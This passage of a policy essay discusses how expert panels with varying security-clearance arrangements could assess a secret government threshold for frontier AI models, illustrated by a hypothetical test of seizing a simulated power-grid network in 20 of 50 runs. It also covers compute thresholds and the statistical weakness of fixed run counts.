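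Clearance rules limit who can serve under every arrangement except the first. They do the least harm with separate reviewers, because the reviewers don't vote on the recommendations. But with only two or three reviewers, one person's ties to the NSA matter a great deal, so the panel should choose the reviewers itself.

### Is the secret threshold sensible?

Suppose the government has set a threshold for covered frontier models and asks a panel whether it is sensible. As in the hypothetical NSA test, a model is covered if it takes control of a copy of a power company's network in at least 20 of 50 runs. The table shows what each kind of panel could publish if officials were reasonably cooperative.

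| Part of the question | No access | Fully cleared panel | Cleared subgroup | Separate reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the threshold measure the right danger? | What it ought to measure, with reasons | Whether it does, in general terms | Both | What it ought to measure, and whether the NSA's tests match |
| Are the tests sound? | A recommended method | A conclusion without the records | The same, and how many of the subgroup agreed | Answers to specific claims, such as "the NSA tested each model at least 50 times" |
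| Is 20 in 50 the right level? | Its own proposed threshold | "Too high", "too low" or "about right" | The same, with the full panel's public reasons | Its own threshold, and perhaps whether the secret one is stricter |
| Are the consequences reasonable? | A full answer about the published rules | The same | The same | The same |

A panel without access could do more than the table suggests. It could propose a public screen alongside the secret tests, so that developers would know early whether to expect a review. De Mooy discusses a threshold for the computation used in training, which an earlier federal rule set at 10^26 operations and the EU set at 10^25. Companies can measure this computation easily, but a little extra training can make a finished model more capable while hardly changing the total. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be ready to replace such a measure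 as well as update the threshold.

Uncleared statisticians could also find a weakness in the invented threshold if they knew how many runs the NSA used. If the runs are independent, a model that succeeds 35% of the time in the long run would still reach 20 successes in about 27% of such tests, while a model that succeeds 45% of the time would fall short in about 20% of them. Luck would often decide whether the government reviewed a borderline model. The NSA could fix this with more runs for models near the threshold. The public version of the invented committee's finding left out the number of runs, so outsiders would not have noticed the problem.

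The right threshold also depends on what happens to a model that crosses it, which people can debate without a security clearance. Under the published order, the developer can volunteer the model for up to 30 days of government access, so a threshold that is too low mostly wastes time. If officials also used the threshold to justify restrictions like those on Anthropic's models in June, the same mistake would do far more harm, including to people who use AI to find and fix security flaws.

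The public can't judge whether a model that succeeds 20 times in 50 would give attackers something they don't already have. The answer may depend on intelligence about foreign hackers. Separate reviewers could check a written claim from the panel, such as "no foreign government is known to have an AI system that performs this well". But publishing the verdict "contradicted" would reveal a secret, and the NSA might refuse to release it. Before showing officials any claims, the panel should therefore agree with them on which answers it can publish. Otherwise officials could release the convenient answers and classify the rest.

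Separate reviewers seem best for this question, because most of the answer is public and only a few facts are secret. A cleared subgroup would do better if the panel didn't know what to ask, for instance because the NSA had seen an unpublished kind of attack. The panel could reduce the risk of missing something like this by also asking its reviewers whether anything they had read would change its recommendations. If officials won't let the panel publish even a yes or no, it should probably do without the secret evidence and say in its report what it asked for and who refused.
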